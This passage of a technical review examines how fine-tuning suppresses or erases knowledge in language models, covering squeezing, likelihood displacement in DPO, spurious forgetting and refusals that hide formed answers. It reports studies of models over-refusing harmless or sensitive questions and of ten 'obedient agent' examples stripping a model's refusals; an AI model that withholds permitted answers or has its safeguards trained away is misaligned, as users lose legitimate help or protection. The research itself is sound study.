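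Ren and Sutherland observed this kind of spillover during SFT. They trained small Pythia and Qwen1.5 models on 5,000 examples and regularly measured the probability of replies outside the training set. Paraphrases of a training reply became more likely at first, then less likely as training concentrated probability on the exact wording. Scrambled versions of the reply became less likely throughout. A reply to one training question also became more likely as an answer to other questions. The researchers suggest this may be why fine-tuned models sometimes use facts from one answer in another. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) applies the same equation to the first token of a reply in a study of models that refuse harmless requests.

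The prediction that answers keep their order therefore applies to a special case. It is most plausible when fine-tuning is brief, the model is tested on the same question it was trained on, and the target answer's unembedding vector is unlike those of the competing answers.

### What the loss leaves undetermined

The cross-entropy loss for one question depends only on the target's probability. After the step in the example, the loss is $-\log 0.604$, or about 0.50. It would be the same if "Olympia" and "Tacoma" swapped probabilities. Two models can therefore fit a training example equally well but divide the remaining probability very differently.

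Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, study a similar blind spot in measures of behaviour. Their alignment score $S$ is the total probability of replies that meet some standard, such as being safe. It does not record how probability is divided among the safe replies or among the unsafe ones. For a single token with freely moving logits, they find that one SFT step changes the score by approximately

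$$\Delta S \approx \eta\, S(1-S)\left[\sum_i (u_i - v_i)\,t_i \;-\; S\sum_i u_i^2 \;+\; (1-S)\sum_i v_i^2\right]$$

Here $u_i$ is the probability of token $i$ among aligned outputs, $v_i$ is its probability among the other outputs, and $t_i$ is its share of the training targets. The first sum is the effect of the training data. The other two depend only on the model's current probabilities, and Huang and colleagues call them the rebound force. A highly aligned model that concentrates its aligned outputs on a few tokens has a large $\sum u_i^2$, which makes its alignment easier to reverse. Two models with the same score can therefore respond differently to the same further training.

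After some basic instruction training, researchers fine-tuned base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B in three stages. They trained the models on safe replies, then in the opposite direction until their safety scores were close to the original level, and then on safe replies again. Models that had trained longer in the first stage became safe faster in the third, even though all of them started that stage with similar scores. The researchers found the same pattern with positive and negative film reviews, and with a type of training that makes models behave badly well beyond the topic of the examples.

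The second training stage reversed the behaviour but left some effects of the first. That fits suppression, although these experiments measured tendencies such as safety and tone rather than facts. Huang and colleagues did not directly measure the forces in their equation because this is impractical for large models. They also limit the theory to SFT on small datasets and leave DPO for later work.

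In another experiment, they trained models on four sets of safe replies, ranging from a single fixed template to replies in many styles. Among models with equal safety scores, those trained on more uniform replies lost their safe behaviour faster during later training, even when that training used ordinary instructions unrelated to safety. By analogy, suppression trained with one stock phrase may be easier to undo than suppression trained with varied replies, but the experiment did not test whether factual answers return.

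### Penalising the correct answer

Some training lowers the correct answer directly. Developers may use it as a negative example when they want a model to stop giving dangerous information, for instance. The simplest version reverses the sign of the gradient step, so that $z_i$ changes to $z_i + \eta(p_i - y_i)$, where $y$ now marks the penalised token. Starting from the same logits, three steps of size 2 against "Olympia" give these results, with probabilities in brackets:

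| Token | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympia | 3 (64.4%) | 2.29 (37.9%) | 1.05 (7.5%) | -0.80 (0.3%) |
| Seattle | 2 (23.7%) | 2.47 (45.6%) | 3.39 (78.4%) | 4.95 (95.4%) |
| unsure | 1 (8.7%) | 1.17 (12.4%) | 1.42 (11.0%) | 1.64 (3.5%) |
| Tacoma | 0 (3.2%) | 0.06 (4.1%) | 0.15 (3.1%) | 0.21 (0.8%) |

"Olympia" falls one place at each step and ends up last. The push against it equals $\eta(1 - p_y)$, which grows as "Olympia" becomes less likely. In SFT toward "unsure", the push on "Olympia" weakens instead.

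"Seattle" gains more probability than "Olympia" loses, because "unsure" and "Tacoma" also lose some. The model now assigns high probability to a wrong answer that no training example contained. "Tacoma" moves up from rank 4 to rank 3, although its probability drops by about three quarters. The three tokens that training did not penalize keep their order, and the gaps between them widen.

### The squeezing effect

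Ren and Sutherland call this concentration of probability the squeezing effect. For a simple classifier with fixed features, they prove that penalising a token always lowers its probability and always raises that of the most likely other token. The effect on the remaining tokens depends on the starting probabilities. If all tokens start out equally likely, the unpenalised ones gain equally, but if one token already dominates, nearly all the others lose probability.

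Penalising one token can lower the probability of a correct answer elsewhere in the distribution while barely changing its rank. The effect is strongest when the penalised token was already unlikely. In a simulation with 50 possible outputs, Ren and Sutherland first penalised the most likely output, and its probability moved to other likely ones. When they instead penalised an output with a probability of about 0.00001, the leading output gained probability and all the others lost it, including several that had been fairly likely.

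Luo, Deng and colleagues reproduced the effect in a small model with three classes (*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization*, 2026). They trained the model to choose class 0 and then penalised class 1. Classes 1 and 2 both lost probability, and only class 0 gained. Their analysis shows that ordinary training shrinks prediction errors, while a penalty makes them grow, and they grow fastest in the directions where the loss curves most sharply.

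In language models, the evidence comes mainly from DPO on replies written in advance. Ren and Sutherland found that nearly every reply they tracked became less likely over time, including both the preferred and rejected ones. To find out where the probability had gone, they summed the log-probability of the model's top-ranked token at each position. The total rose from -113 to -63 over eight passes through the data. During SFT, the log-probability of the preferred replies had risen by less, from -130 to -90.

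They also tested the explanation by changing the training. If penalties on unlikely replies cause the squeezing, making the rejected replies more likely beforehand should weaken it. They included those replies in SFT and then ran DPO. The top-ranked tokens gained probability more slowly, and other replies lost it more slowly. After four passes of DPO, the resulting model's replies beat those of a normally trained model in 69% of comparisons judged by ChatGPT and 60% of those judged by Claude. These experiments used models with at most 2.8 billion parameters and measured whole replies, so they do not show how far a single factual answer would fall in a large model.

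### Likelihood displacement in DPO

DPO combines a reward with a penalty, and in the simplest case this prevents squeezing. If the preferred and rejected replies are single tokens that answer the same question, the $p_i$ terms from the two parts cancel. With free logits, one step then changes each logit by

$$\Delta z_i = \eta\, c\,(y_i^+ - y_i^-)$$

The superscripts mark the preferred and rejected tokens, and $c$ is a positive number that shrinks as the model separates them. If "unsure" is preferred to "Olympia", the logit for "unsure" rises, the logit for "Olympia" falls by the same amount, and those for "Seattle" and "Tacoma" don't change. Suppose "Olympia" starts at 3, "unsure" at 1, and the other two at 2 and 0. After a total shift of 2 in each direction, "Olympia" is at 1 and "unsure" is at 3, so "Olympia" ranks third. A further shift of 2 puts it last. Ren and Sutherland acknowledge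 this cancellation, but argue that squeezing still dominates when the contexts are dissimilar. Longer replies make the contexts differ, because each token's context includes the words before it.

The free-logit equation also implies that the preferred token always becomes more likely. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) found that training real models to prefer a reply often makes that reply less likely, an effect they call likelihood displacement. In their simplest test, they trained a model on one prompt with two single-token replies. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01 on average, and "Yes" was among the tokens whose probability rose most. When they trained Llama 3 8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", "Sure" became less likely, while "No" and "Never" became more likely.

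Razin and colleagues trace the effect to the shared parameters. When DPO changes the hidden state, a token's logit moves in proportion to $\langle W_i, W_{+} - W_{-}\rangle$, the overlap between its unembedding vector and the difference between the preferred and rejected vectors. In an invented one-dimensional example, the preferred token "No" has vector -1, the rejected token "Never" has -2, and "Yes" has +1. The preferred vector minus the rejected one is +1, so a unit step raises the hidden state by 1. That lowers the logit of "No" by 1 and "Never" by 2, but raises "Yes" by 1. Training widens the gap between "No" and "Never" as intended, but "Yes" rises relative to both. A real model's output layer also changes, which raises the logit of "No" and may or may not outweigh this loss.

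For longer replies, the researchers developed a score that rises when the hidden states for the preferred and rejected replies are similar. They ran DPO on groups of 512 examples, and the probability of the preferred replies fell more in groups with higher scores. The number of wording differences between the replies did not predict how much it fell.

The same problem weakened safety training. Razin and colleagues had Llama 3 8B Instruct write two replies to each unsafe request, then used DPO to train it to favour refusals. For more than 70% of the requests, both replies were already refusals, so the training penalised one refusal in favour of another. The model's refusal rate on the training requests fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Training on only the 5% of examples with the least similar replies, after adjusting for length, prevented the drop.

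Training a model to prefer a correct answer to a close variant, such as "Olympia" to "Olympia, Washington", might lower the probability of both. A penalty that moves probability away from refusals can lead the model to give replies that earlier training had made unlikely.

### What a rank can and cannot reveal

If these equations describe real models well enough, ranks should be a good way to detect suppression caused by training toward another reply. The correct answer should rank just below the tokens that the training examples favoured, and the other candidates should roughly keep their order from the base model. Researchers can check both predictions by removing the trained tokens from the fine-tuned model's ranking and comparing the rest with the base model's ranking.

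When training directly penalizes a correct answer, the answer's rank may not show whether it was suppressed or forgotten. An answer that falls from first place to 40,000th counts as a miss at Hits@100, just as a forgotten one does. A rank below chance would indicate suppression, but a falling answer first passes through the ranks that a never-trained reference model would give it. If training stops there, the rank will match the prediction for forgetting even if the hidden states still encode the answer.

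The tokens that gained probability offer a further, inconclusive clue. Training toward "unsure" should raise the probability of "unsure", while a penalty on "Olympia" should mostly raise the probability of "Seattle", the base model's second choice. But a model that has lost the fact may also default to "Seattle".

Many models go through SFT and then DPO or reinforcement learning, which can penalise replies. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends Ren and Sutherland's analysis to GRPO, where the effective learning rate varies from token to token and the training replies change at every round. The final model's ranks reflect all these stages combined, so researchers need copies of the model saved between stages to tell which one lowered an answer.

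## Whether behaviour or representation changes first

Copies of a model saved throughout fine-tuning can show whether its output changes before the hidden states that support it do. If the output changes first, a short run may only suppress an answer that a longer run would destroy. Luo and colleagues studied this order in an artificial language because they knew all its rules and could check which ones the model had kept.

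### An artificial grammar with half its rules deleted

The language comes from the Random Hierarchy Model, a grammar that builds each sequence from the top down. It starts with one of 24 symbols, replaces it with a pair of symbols, then replaces each of those with another pair. After four rounds, the sequence has 16 symbols, which are the tokens the model sees. In the main experiment, the grammar can replace each symbol at every level with any of six pairs. No pair stands for two symbols at the same level, so each sequence has only one derivation.

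Luo and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer with 12.6 million parameters to predict the next token in these sequences. After a million steps, they deleted three of the six pairs for every symbol and fine-tuned the model on sequences built from the other three. The fine-tuning data contained no new rules, and only the ordinary cross-entropy gradient pushed the model away from the deleted ones.

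The researchers first measured how often the model still used deleted rules. At each checkpoint, they had the model generate 8,192 sequences and worked out which rules had produced them. A model that follows the full grammar uses a deleted rule half the time.

To test the hidden states, they replaced one kept pair in a sequence with a deleted pair for the same symbol and calculated

$$q = \frac{1}{d}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\hat h(x)\cdot \hat h(Rx)\right]$$

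Here $x$ is the original sequence, $Rx$ is the altered one, and $\hat h$ is the hidden state just before the last token, with each of its $d$ entries rescaled to a common mean and spread. A $q$ value near 1 means the model treats the deleted pair as equivalent to the kept one. For comparison, the researchers also swapped in a different symbol, which shows how low $q$ falls when the meaning changes.

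The third measurement was the prediction loss on the last token of sequences in which kept rules led to that token but deleted rules generated the rest. To predict the token well, the model had to interpret rules that it no longer used.

Use of deleted rules fell from one half to near zero early in fine-tuning, at every level of the grammar. Meanwhile $q$ stayed close to 1, and the loss with deleted rules in the context stayed close to the best achievable value. Both got worse at about the same time, only after orders of magnitude more steps. The pattern was the same with eight and ten pairs per symbol.

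Luo and colleagues confirmed the result with a linear probe. They trained it to identify a symbol from hidden states on sequences that used only kept rules, then tested it on sequences that used deleted rules. The probe's training data included no deleted rules, so it could succeed only if the model still represented deleted and kept rules in the same way.

### Reading a rule and producing it

These tests show that the model could still read the deleted rules, but reading a rule is different from producing it. A language model might recognise "Olympia" in a prompt and still fail to produce the name when asked for the capital of Washington. Luo and colleagues also gave the model the first half of a sequence, written partly with deleted rules, and let it write the second half. It usually identified the symbol behind the first half and wrote a continuation that fitted that symbol, but it used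 almost entirely kept rules, even though the first half contained deleted ones.

Retraining on the full grammar tested production more directly. Between the early drop in output and the later loss of representations, the model relearned the rules at the upper three levels faster than a new network learned them. But relearning began to take longer while the probe was still almost perfectly accurate, so fine-tuning was making the rules harder to restore before the probe's accuracy showed any loss. At the bottom level, relearning always took longer than learning from scratch, because a new network learns those rules within very few steps and has no suppression to undo. This test used only one run.

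### Why the output changes first

Luo and colleagues attribute the fast change to a consistent gradient signal. At the bottom level, each token initially has about six possible partners, each with a probability of about 1/6. In the fine-tuning data it has about three, each at about 1/3. Every batch therefore lowers the probability of the deleted partners, and the output layer can make this change using features the model already has.

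The signal is weaker for rules higher in the grammar. Many combinations of rules connect two tokens whose only common ancestor is near the top, so deleting half of the rules changes the probability of any one token less. If $m_{\text{keep}}$ is the number of pairs kept per symbol and $\ell$ is the level, counting from the bottom, the time to suppression follows

$$t_\ell \propto m_{\text{keep}}^{\ell/2}$$

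With three pairs kept, the top level should take about 5.2 times as many steps as the bottom level. The measured curves fit this scaling, but the derivation assumes fixed features and holds only for the bottom level. A linear approximation of the network around its pretrained weights matched the timing at the bottom level but was too slow at the higher levels. The real network must therefore have adapted some of its features, even while it treated deleted and kept rules alike.

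They attribute the slow loss of representations to noise. Each batch is a random sample, so its gradient differs a little from the average, and these differences move the weights even when the average gradient has no effect on the deleted rules. The optimiser, Adam, makes each update roughly as large as the learning rate $\eta$, whatever the size of the gradient. Updates that keep pointing the same way move a weight by about $\eta t$ in $t$ steps, while updates in random directions move it by only about $\eta\sqrt{t}$. The time needed to move a distance $D$ is therefore

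$$t_{\text{steady}} \approx \frac{D}{\eta} \qquad\qquad t_{\text{random}} \approx \left(\frac{D}{\eta}\right)^2$$

Tripling the learning rate should make suppression three times as fast and the loss of representations nine times as fast. Luo and colleagues tested three learning rates, the highest ten times the lowest, and both predictions held. A lower learning rate therefore lengthens the period in which a rule is suppressed but still represented.

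Continued training against the deleted rules might also have damaged their representations. To test this, the researchers changed the loss to ignore any wrong token whose logit was more than 8 below the top one, which means the token was more than about 3,000 times less probable than the top one. Use of deleted rules then levelled off at a small value instead of falling further, but the representations deteriorated on the same schedule as before.

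Two common ways of restraining the weights affected the slow loss of representations but not the timing of suppression, which needs only a small movement of the weights. Weight decay shrinks every weight toward zero by a fraction $\eta\lambda$ at each step, and takes about $1/(\eta\lambda)$ steps to have its full effect. For a learning rate of 0.0001 and a $\lambda$ of 0.1, that is 100,000 steps. When this time was shorter than the time noise needed to erase the representations, they disappeared sooner. Pulling the weights toward their pretrained values delayed the disappearance, and a strong enough pull prevented it for the whole run.

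### The same test with French

Luo and colleagues then pretrained an eight-layer model with 34 million parameters on English and French text. They machine-translated more than 400,000 documents from each language, then rebuilt every document by choosing each sentence's language at random. They pretrained the model for 100,000 steps, covering 3.28 billion tokens, then fine-tuned it on English alone for another 100,000 steps.

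The model's rate of writing French dropped rapidly, well before step 100. To test whether it still understood French, the researchers compared its hidden states for normal sentences and for the same sentences with the word order scrambled. These became much more similar only after about step 100, a sign that the model was losing its ability to tell meaningful French from jumbled words. Until then, coherent French context had helped it predict French text as much as English context helped it predict English. By the end of fine-tuning, the French context gave almost no help.

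When the researchers returned the model to bilingual text before its representations began to deteriorate, its French recovered almost immediately. When they did so at step 1,000 or later, it needed nearly as much retraining as a model that had learned only English. The changes occurred in the same order as in the grammar experiment, but the gap between them was much shorter. At this batch size, 100 steps cover about 3.3 million tokens (0.1% of pretraining) and 1,000 steps about 33 million (1%). A fine-tuning run of ordinary length could pass through the whole period in which French was suppressed but recoverable.

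The result held when the model kept French instead of English, when Turkish replaced French, and when the researchers turned off weight decay, although they fine-tuned only once in each setting. The largest models they tried were versions of Qwen2.5-Coder with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, fine-tuned on Python code with a single style of indentation or text formatting. In these models, they found a similar separation only "in limited cases".

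### Facts that return after a little training

A model may lose particular facts differently from general skills such as grammar and language. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) tested facts about invented people, each with six attributes such as a birthday and a university. They pretrained a model on biographies of 100,000 people, taught it to answer questions about them, and then fine-tuned it on questions about 20,000 new people.

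Within 150 steps of fine-tuning, the model's first-token accuracy on the original questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. The researchers took copies from throughout the run, briefly retrained each on half of the original questions and tested it on the other half. Copies from the first 150 steps then answered nearly all the test questions correctly, and one from the end of fine-tuning still scored 96%. Because the two halves did not overlap, retraining could not have taught the model the answers to the test questions. The recovery test was also stricter than the first-token measure, because it required the whole answer to match.

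This is better evidence of suppressed facts than the grammar results, because the model had to produce the answers. Zheng and colleagues call the effect spurious forgetting and attribute it to a loss of "task alignment", the model's ability to apply what it knows to a particular kind of task. The first 150 steps changed the weights along much the same directions as the original question training had, which suggests these steps were undoing that training. Later steps moved the weights along quite different directions, especially in the lowest layers.

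They therefore tried freezing the lower layers, leaving those weights unchanged during fine-tuning. The table compares this with other methods, all of which learned the new facts with over 99% accuracy.

| Method | Accuracy on the original questions |
|---|---|
| Ordinary sequential fine-tuning | 11.2% |
| Subtracting part of the early weight change | 22.6% |
| Freezing the seven lowest layers and stopping early | 44.2% |
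| Mixing in 20% of the old questions | 76.9% |
| Mixing in 50% of the old questions | 80.6% |

Freezing layers quadrupled accuracy on the original questions without using any old data, but the model still answered most of them incorrectly. Freezing also limits what a model can learn. When Zheng and colleagues taught Llama 3 8B Instruct a series of new facts, freezing one layer after the first batch raised the success rate from 62.5% to 70.9%, while freezing six layers from the start lowered it to 51.5%.

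In another experiment, training Llama 2 7B Chat on ten examples that gave it the identity of an absolutely obedient agent reduced its refusal rate on harmful requests from 100% to zero. Training it on ten harmful requests paired with refusals then raised the rate to about 99%. This recovery suggests that the model had kept most of what it needed to refuse, although ten examples may be enough to teach refusal to a model that lacks it. A tendency to refuse is also different from a store of facts.

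In a follow-up, *Real-Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning*, Wang (2025) argues that fine-tuning aligns a model with a task over only the first three to five tokens of its output, and that if later training disturbs those tokens, the rest of the reply goes wrong too. Wang scores alignment from 0 to 1 at each position. For Qwen2.5-3B, the score was 0.85 at the first token, 0.58 at the fifth and 0.42 at the tenth. Freezing layers barely changed the depth of alignment, from 2.8 tokens to 2.9.

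Wang claims to distinguish spurious from true forgetting with an accuracy of 86.2% to 90.6%. Wang classifies forgetting as spurious if the first token is poorly aligned but the average hidden states have changed little. That average could stay similar even if the model lost many individual facts. Wang also locates the damage mainly in the output layer, whereas Zheng and colleagues found the lowest layers crucial. The measurements come from CLINC-150 and 20 Newsgroups, two classification datasets with short labels, so it is unclear how far a depth of ten or more tokens applies to them.

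### A shift that moves every old fact

In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) offer a different explanation of how a model can stop recalling many facts at once yet still retain them. They pretrained a transformer on two sets of biographies, A and B, then trained it on new ones that overlapped only with B. Recall of A collapsed, partly recovered without further training on A, and then slowly declined. Recall of B hardly changed at first.

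They reproduced this pattern in a two-layer network that links subjects to answers. It represents the subject of fact $i$ as

$$k_i = \sqrt{\alpha}\,\mu + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,e_i$$

The vector $\mu$ is common to all subjects, $e_i$ is specific to one, and $\alpha$ sets how much they have in common. Because of the common part, learning a new fact also moves the hidden states of old ones. To a good approximation, the hidden state $h_a$ of an old fact changes at the rate

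$$\dot h_a = -\alpha\,\bar\delta$$

Here $\bar\delta$ is the average gradient of the new facts' losses with respect to their hidden states. It is the same for every old fact, so the old facts all move together. In the small network, the answers to A come from one half of the vocabulary, and the answers to B and to the new facts come from the other. The shared movement raises the second half, so its answers outrank the answers to A. At the lowest point, the correct answer for most facts in A still ranked first among the answers in its own half.

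This mechanism can make a correct answer fall very far in rank without any loss of knowledge. If each half contained 1,000 answers, a correct old answer could drop from rank 1 to rank 1,001 and count as a miss under Hits@100. A ranking limited to the old answers would still place it first, showing that the model had kept the fact.

Recovery depends on normalisation, a step that gives every hidden state the same length before the output layer reads it. A larger common shift then leaves less room for the part of the hidden state that identifies a fact. Palit and colleagues describe the size $s$ of the shift with

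$$\dot s = \alpha\sqrt{d}\;\frac{\sigma\left(\sigma\gamma_{\text{sh}} - s\,\gamma_{\text{ind}}\right)}{\left(s^2+\sigma^2\right)^{3/2}}$$

where $d$ is the length of the hidden-state vector and $\sigma$ is the size of the fact-specific part. The two $\gamma$ terms measure how far the shared and fact-specific parts favour the correct new answers over the model's current predictions. At first the fact-specific parts point to wrong answers, so $\gamma_{\text{ind}}$ is negative and the shift grows. Once the model has learned the new facts, $\gamma_{\text{ind}}$ becomes positive, the shift gets in the way, and training reverses it. Without normalisation, the old facts never came back.

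Removing the shift restored A almost entirely at the lowest point of the collapse, but it helped less as fine-tuning continued. It barely helped B, which declined steadily because its facts shared answers with the new ones. In a language model with ordinary pretraining, removing a single direction from each weight update recovered old facts. Without this, recall recovered only if the new subjects gave no clue to their answers.

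The shift does not obviously explain the collapse that Zheng and colleagues observed, because the new people's universities, cities and other attributes came from the same lists as the old people's. In the small network, spreading the new answers over the whole vocabulary led to gradual forgetting instead. The slow losses may also have different causes. Luo and colleagues deleted rules without adding any, and noise caused the loss. Palit and colleagues added facts, and each old fact's hidden state drifted toward the answers of the new facts with the most similar subjects.

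### How far small models speak for large ones

An older experiment on Llama 2 7B fits the idea that output changes first. In *Unforgettable Generalization in Language Models*, Zhang, Choshen and Andreas (2024) fine-tuned the model on each of 21 two-choice tasks, then trained it on random answers to make it fail at them. The effect on held-out questions varied widely. Accuracy fell to the chance level of 50% on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, but stayed at 86% on easy science questions. Training on random answers to science questions could even make the model worse at judging whether one sentence follows from another, while its answers to other science questions stayed accurate.

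Linear probes on the hidden states still distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones about as well as before, even on tasks the model now failed. But Zhang and colleagues stopped training as soon as test accuracy fell below 50%, so on the tasks where the method worked, they examined the model just after its behaviour had changed. The two-timescale account predicts that representations are still intact at that point. Also, unlike the grammar probes, these probes were trained on correct examples of the same task, so they may have learned part of it themselves.

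Zhang, Cao and colleagues found that pseudo forgetting comes before actual forgetting in instruction-tuned models, which is some evidence beyond small transformers that behaviour changes before representation. The length of the gap does not generalise, because it ranged from orders of magnitude in the grammar to a few hundred steps in the bilingual model, and nobody has measured it for individual facts in a large aligned model.

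The grammar also differs from factual knowledge in how often training uses it. Each rule appeared roughly 900,000 times or more in the main model's pretraining, whereas an obscure fact may appear only a few times in a language model's. During fine-tuning, the kept rules still use the symbols that the deleted rules express. By contrast, fine-tuning on customer-service conversations, for example, would make little use of a language model's knowledge of state capitals.

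Luo and colleagues kept the learning rate constant, but developers often reduce it during fine-tuning, which would help preserve suppressed knowledge if noise causes the drift. In that case, the squared distance that the weights move is proportional to the sum of the squared learning rates, so lowering the rate linearly to zero would cut the squared distance to about a third of its value in a constant-rate run of the same length.

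The experiments are least informative about DPO and reinforcement learning. Luo and colleagues tested only SFT. Their evidence that the push against deleted rules does not destroy representations may not apply when training directly penalizes a correct answer, with a penalty that grows stronger as the answer becomes less likely.

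## Refusals that withhold an answer the model has formed

A model that refuses a question still computes a score for every token, including those that would have answered it. Researchers can therefore look for suppressed answers in large aligned models by reading these scores at the moment of refusal. Zahraei and Asgari (2025), in *I Am Aligned, But With Whom?*, did this with survey questions about the Middle East and North Africa and found that models sometimes refused while one answer option held more than 75% of the total probability assigned to the options. When models responded without reasoning first, the rate of this "logit leakage" ranged from 5.9% for Llama 3.1 8B to 33.7% for Fanar, an Arabic-focused model.

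A model can strongly prefer a wrong answer, so leakage alone does not show suppressed knowledge. An expanded version of the study, *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, therefore compares the withheld preferences with opinion polls from each country. On the most sensitive questions, the withheld preferences were slightly closer to public opinion than the answers the models did give. The difference depends on which questions count as sensitive, and it concerns opinions rather than facts.

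### Reading an answer from a refusal

The expanded study asked 26 models 864 questions from two large opinion surveys, covering 16 countries. Three were base models and 23 had some alignment fine-tuning. The researchers asked some questions directly, some in a "persona" form ("Imagine you are an average Jordanian") and some in an "observer" form ("How would an average Jordanian respond?"). They also grouped the questions by sensitivity. The most sensitive group had 29 questions, on subjects such as homosexuality, gender roles, religious tolerance and violence.

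When a model refused, the researchers took its first-token probabilities for the answer options and rescaled them to add up to 1. They then calculated the average answer this distribution implies and scored its distance from the survey average. If $p_k$ is the original probability of option $k$ and $h$ is the survey average, the three steps are

$$q_k = \frac{p_k}{\sum_j p_j} \qquad\qquad \hat v = \sum_k k\,q_k \qquad\qquad s = 1 - \frac{|\hat v - h|}{v_{\max} - v_{\min}}$$

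Here $v_{\max}$ and $v_{\min}$ are the ends of the answer scale. A score of 1 means the expected answer equals the survey average, and 0 means the two are at opposite ends of the scale.

In one survey item, people rate the statement that university is more important for a boy than for a girl from 1 (strongly agree) to 4 (strongly disagree). The average answer in Jordan was 3.0. Suppose a model begins its refusal with "I", which has a probability of 97%, while the tokens "1" to "4" have probabilities of 0.1%, 0.3%, 0.5% and 0.1%. Rescaled to add up to 100%, these four become 10%, 30%, 50% and 10%, which gives an expected answer of 2.6. This differs from the Jordanian average by 0.4 out of a possible 3, so the score is 1 − 0.4/3, or about 0.87.

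On the 29 sensitive questions, the withheld distributions scored 0.718, compared with 0.690 for the answers that models gave freely. The withheld distributions scored higher in 19 of the 23 aligned models. An appendix gives the count as 19 of all 26 models. If both counts use the same measure, none of the three base models showed the pattern, which would fit the claim that alignment fine-tuning creates it.

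Zahraei and Asgari checked the method on questions that the models did answer, and the highest-scoring option matched the written answer in 92.5% of nearly 600,000 cases. But there the model was about to write an option, whereas at a refusal the options' total probability may be very small. In the Jordan example the total is 1%, and the score would be the same if it were 0.01%. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), which rescaled option probabilities in the same way, uses this total to check that the result is not just noise, and reports that the average total was typically at least 30%.

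First-token scores are also least reliable for the models that refuse most. Wang and colleagues found that Llama 2 7B Chat's first-token choice differed from its written reply on up to 66.2% of opinion questions, partly because the model refused so many of them. *Look at the Text* reports that first-token answers become less accurate relative to written answers as these mismatches become more common.

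### Refusals across the stages of training

If alignment fine-tuning suppresses answers without damaging the underlying knowledge, refusals should rise while the remaining answers stay accurate. Zahraei and Asgari could test this on OLMo 3, a family of open models, because its developers released copies from successive stages of training. The table shows their results for the 32-billion-parameter model on sensitive questions in the persona form.

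| Stage | Refusal rate | Score on answered questions |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20.5% | 0.477 |
| After SFT | 9.3% | 0.599 |
| After DPO | 18.6% | 0.670 |
| Final instruction-tuned model | 35.7% | 0.667 |

Between SFT and the final model, refusals almost quadrupled while the score on answered questions rose. The base model's 20.5% is harder to interpret because the second model used to detect refusals also counted replies that never reached an answer, which are common in base models.

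A steady score on answered questions is little evidence of how accurate a model would be on the questions it has stopped answering. If the model refused the questions on which it had become less accurate, its average on the rest could stay the same or even improve. The researchers partly addressed this in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo by looking only at cases the model answered at all four stages. The score still rose, from 0.513 in the base model to 0.581 after DPO. A change in the mix of questions therefore can't fully explain the improvement, but this comparison leaves out every case in which the model refused at any stage.

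Alignment does not inevitably make models refuse sensitive questions more often than neutral ones. Across all 26 models, the refusal rate averaged 7.3 percentage points higher on sensitive questions, but GPT-5 refused them slightly less often than neutral ones, and its observer answers to the sensitive questions scored 0.756. Among the aligned models of known size, larger models did not show a significantly bigger increase in refusals.

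Intervening on the models' internal states turned many refusals into answers and some answers into refusals, which is causal evidence that something inside the network controls whether it gives an answer. Such a mechanism could block wrong answers as well as right ones. Zahraei and Asgari also accept that suppression and erasure can happen together, partly because probes of the hidden states suggested that some information about countries was lost in the last layers.

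### Suppressed answers and biased ones

Not every bad result on a sensitive question is a refusal. Zahraei and Asgari divided the 29 questions by how often models refused them and how well the models scored when they did answer:

- They classed 11 questions as suppression failures, which models often refused but answered fairly accurately when they answered at all.
- They classed 9 as cases of biased representation, which models answered readily but inaccurately.
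- They classed the other 9 as well aligned, with few refusals and accurate answers.

The two kinds of failure call for different remedies. Making a model less cautious might lead it to give an answer it had suppressed, but where the model is wrong about public opinion, doing so would only produce more inaccurate answers. The researchers argue that the second kind of failure needs further training.

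The split depends partly on boundaries the researchers chose. When they grouped the questions with a clustering method, all 11 suppression failures fell into the two high-refusal groups, and none of the biased questions did. The method did not separate biased questions from well-aligned ones, so that boundary is still the researchers' choice. Clustering also shows only that models refuse some questions much more often than others, not that they have accurate answers to the questions they often refuse.

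The results by topic further blur the distinction between suppression and bias. The study presents questions about LGBTQ+ people as examples of suppression and questions about gender equality as examples of bias. Models refused the LGBTQ+ questions more often (42% against 22%), but they scored 0.58 on both topics when they answered. The researchers treat a low score as a sign of bias whatever the refusal rate, so the LGBTQ+ questions as a group should also count as an example of bias. Questions about domestic violence are a clearer case of suppression, because models refused 27% of them but scored 0.84 when they answered.

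Changing the form of the question provides better support. On sensitive questions, the refusal rate was 24.1% in the persona form and 17.6% in the observer form. Zahraei and Asgari predicted that if the observer form releases accurate but suppressed answers, the remaining refusals should hide less accurate ones. They found this reversal only on sensitive questions. In the persona form, the distributions behind refusals were closer to the survey data than those behind given answers, and in the observer form they were further away. Both effects were small.

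The observer form also makes the model write its answer, as Tao and colleagues' "unsure" filter did. For example, one version of Tulu 3 refused to say, as an average Qatari, whether it would support a woman as president or prime minister. Asked how an average Qatari would respond, it chose 2 on a four-point scale, almost exactly the survey average. The 15 published examples are not typical, because they all score at least 0.97, while observer answers averaged 0.694 across all questions. The two forms are also different tasks, so a model that declines to play a Qatari citizen may be willing to estimate a poll result even if it never formed an answer to the first request.

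### Testing the gap

The 0.028 difference between withheld and given answers is less than a tenth of a point on a four-point scale. It could also arise because models refuse questions whose answers are easier to predict. For example, Egyptians rated terrorism 1.1 on average, on a scale where 1 means it is never justifiable. A model could match that figure without knowing anything specific to Egypt.

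Zahraei and Asgari respond by comparing refused and answered cases of the same question. For the sensitive questions, the refused cases still scored higher, by 0.025 on average, with a p-value of 0.025. The same test showed no significant difference in one of the two less sensitive groups, and in the other the refused cases scored slightly lower. Correcting for three tests would raise the p-value for the sensitive questions to about 0.075, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

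Comparing cases of the same question does not match them by model or country, so the refused cases may come from models that are more accurate in general. The count of 19 out of 23 reduces this concern because it compares each model with itself. A stricter count provides weaker evidence. Among the 17 instruction-tuned models with both refused and answered cases on the 29 questions, refused distributions were closer to the survey distributions in 11. If either outcome were equally likely for each model, a count of 11 or more would occur about one time in six.

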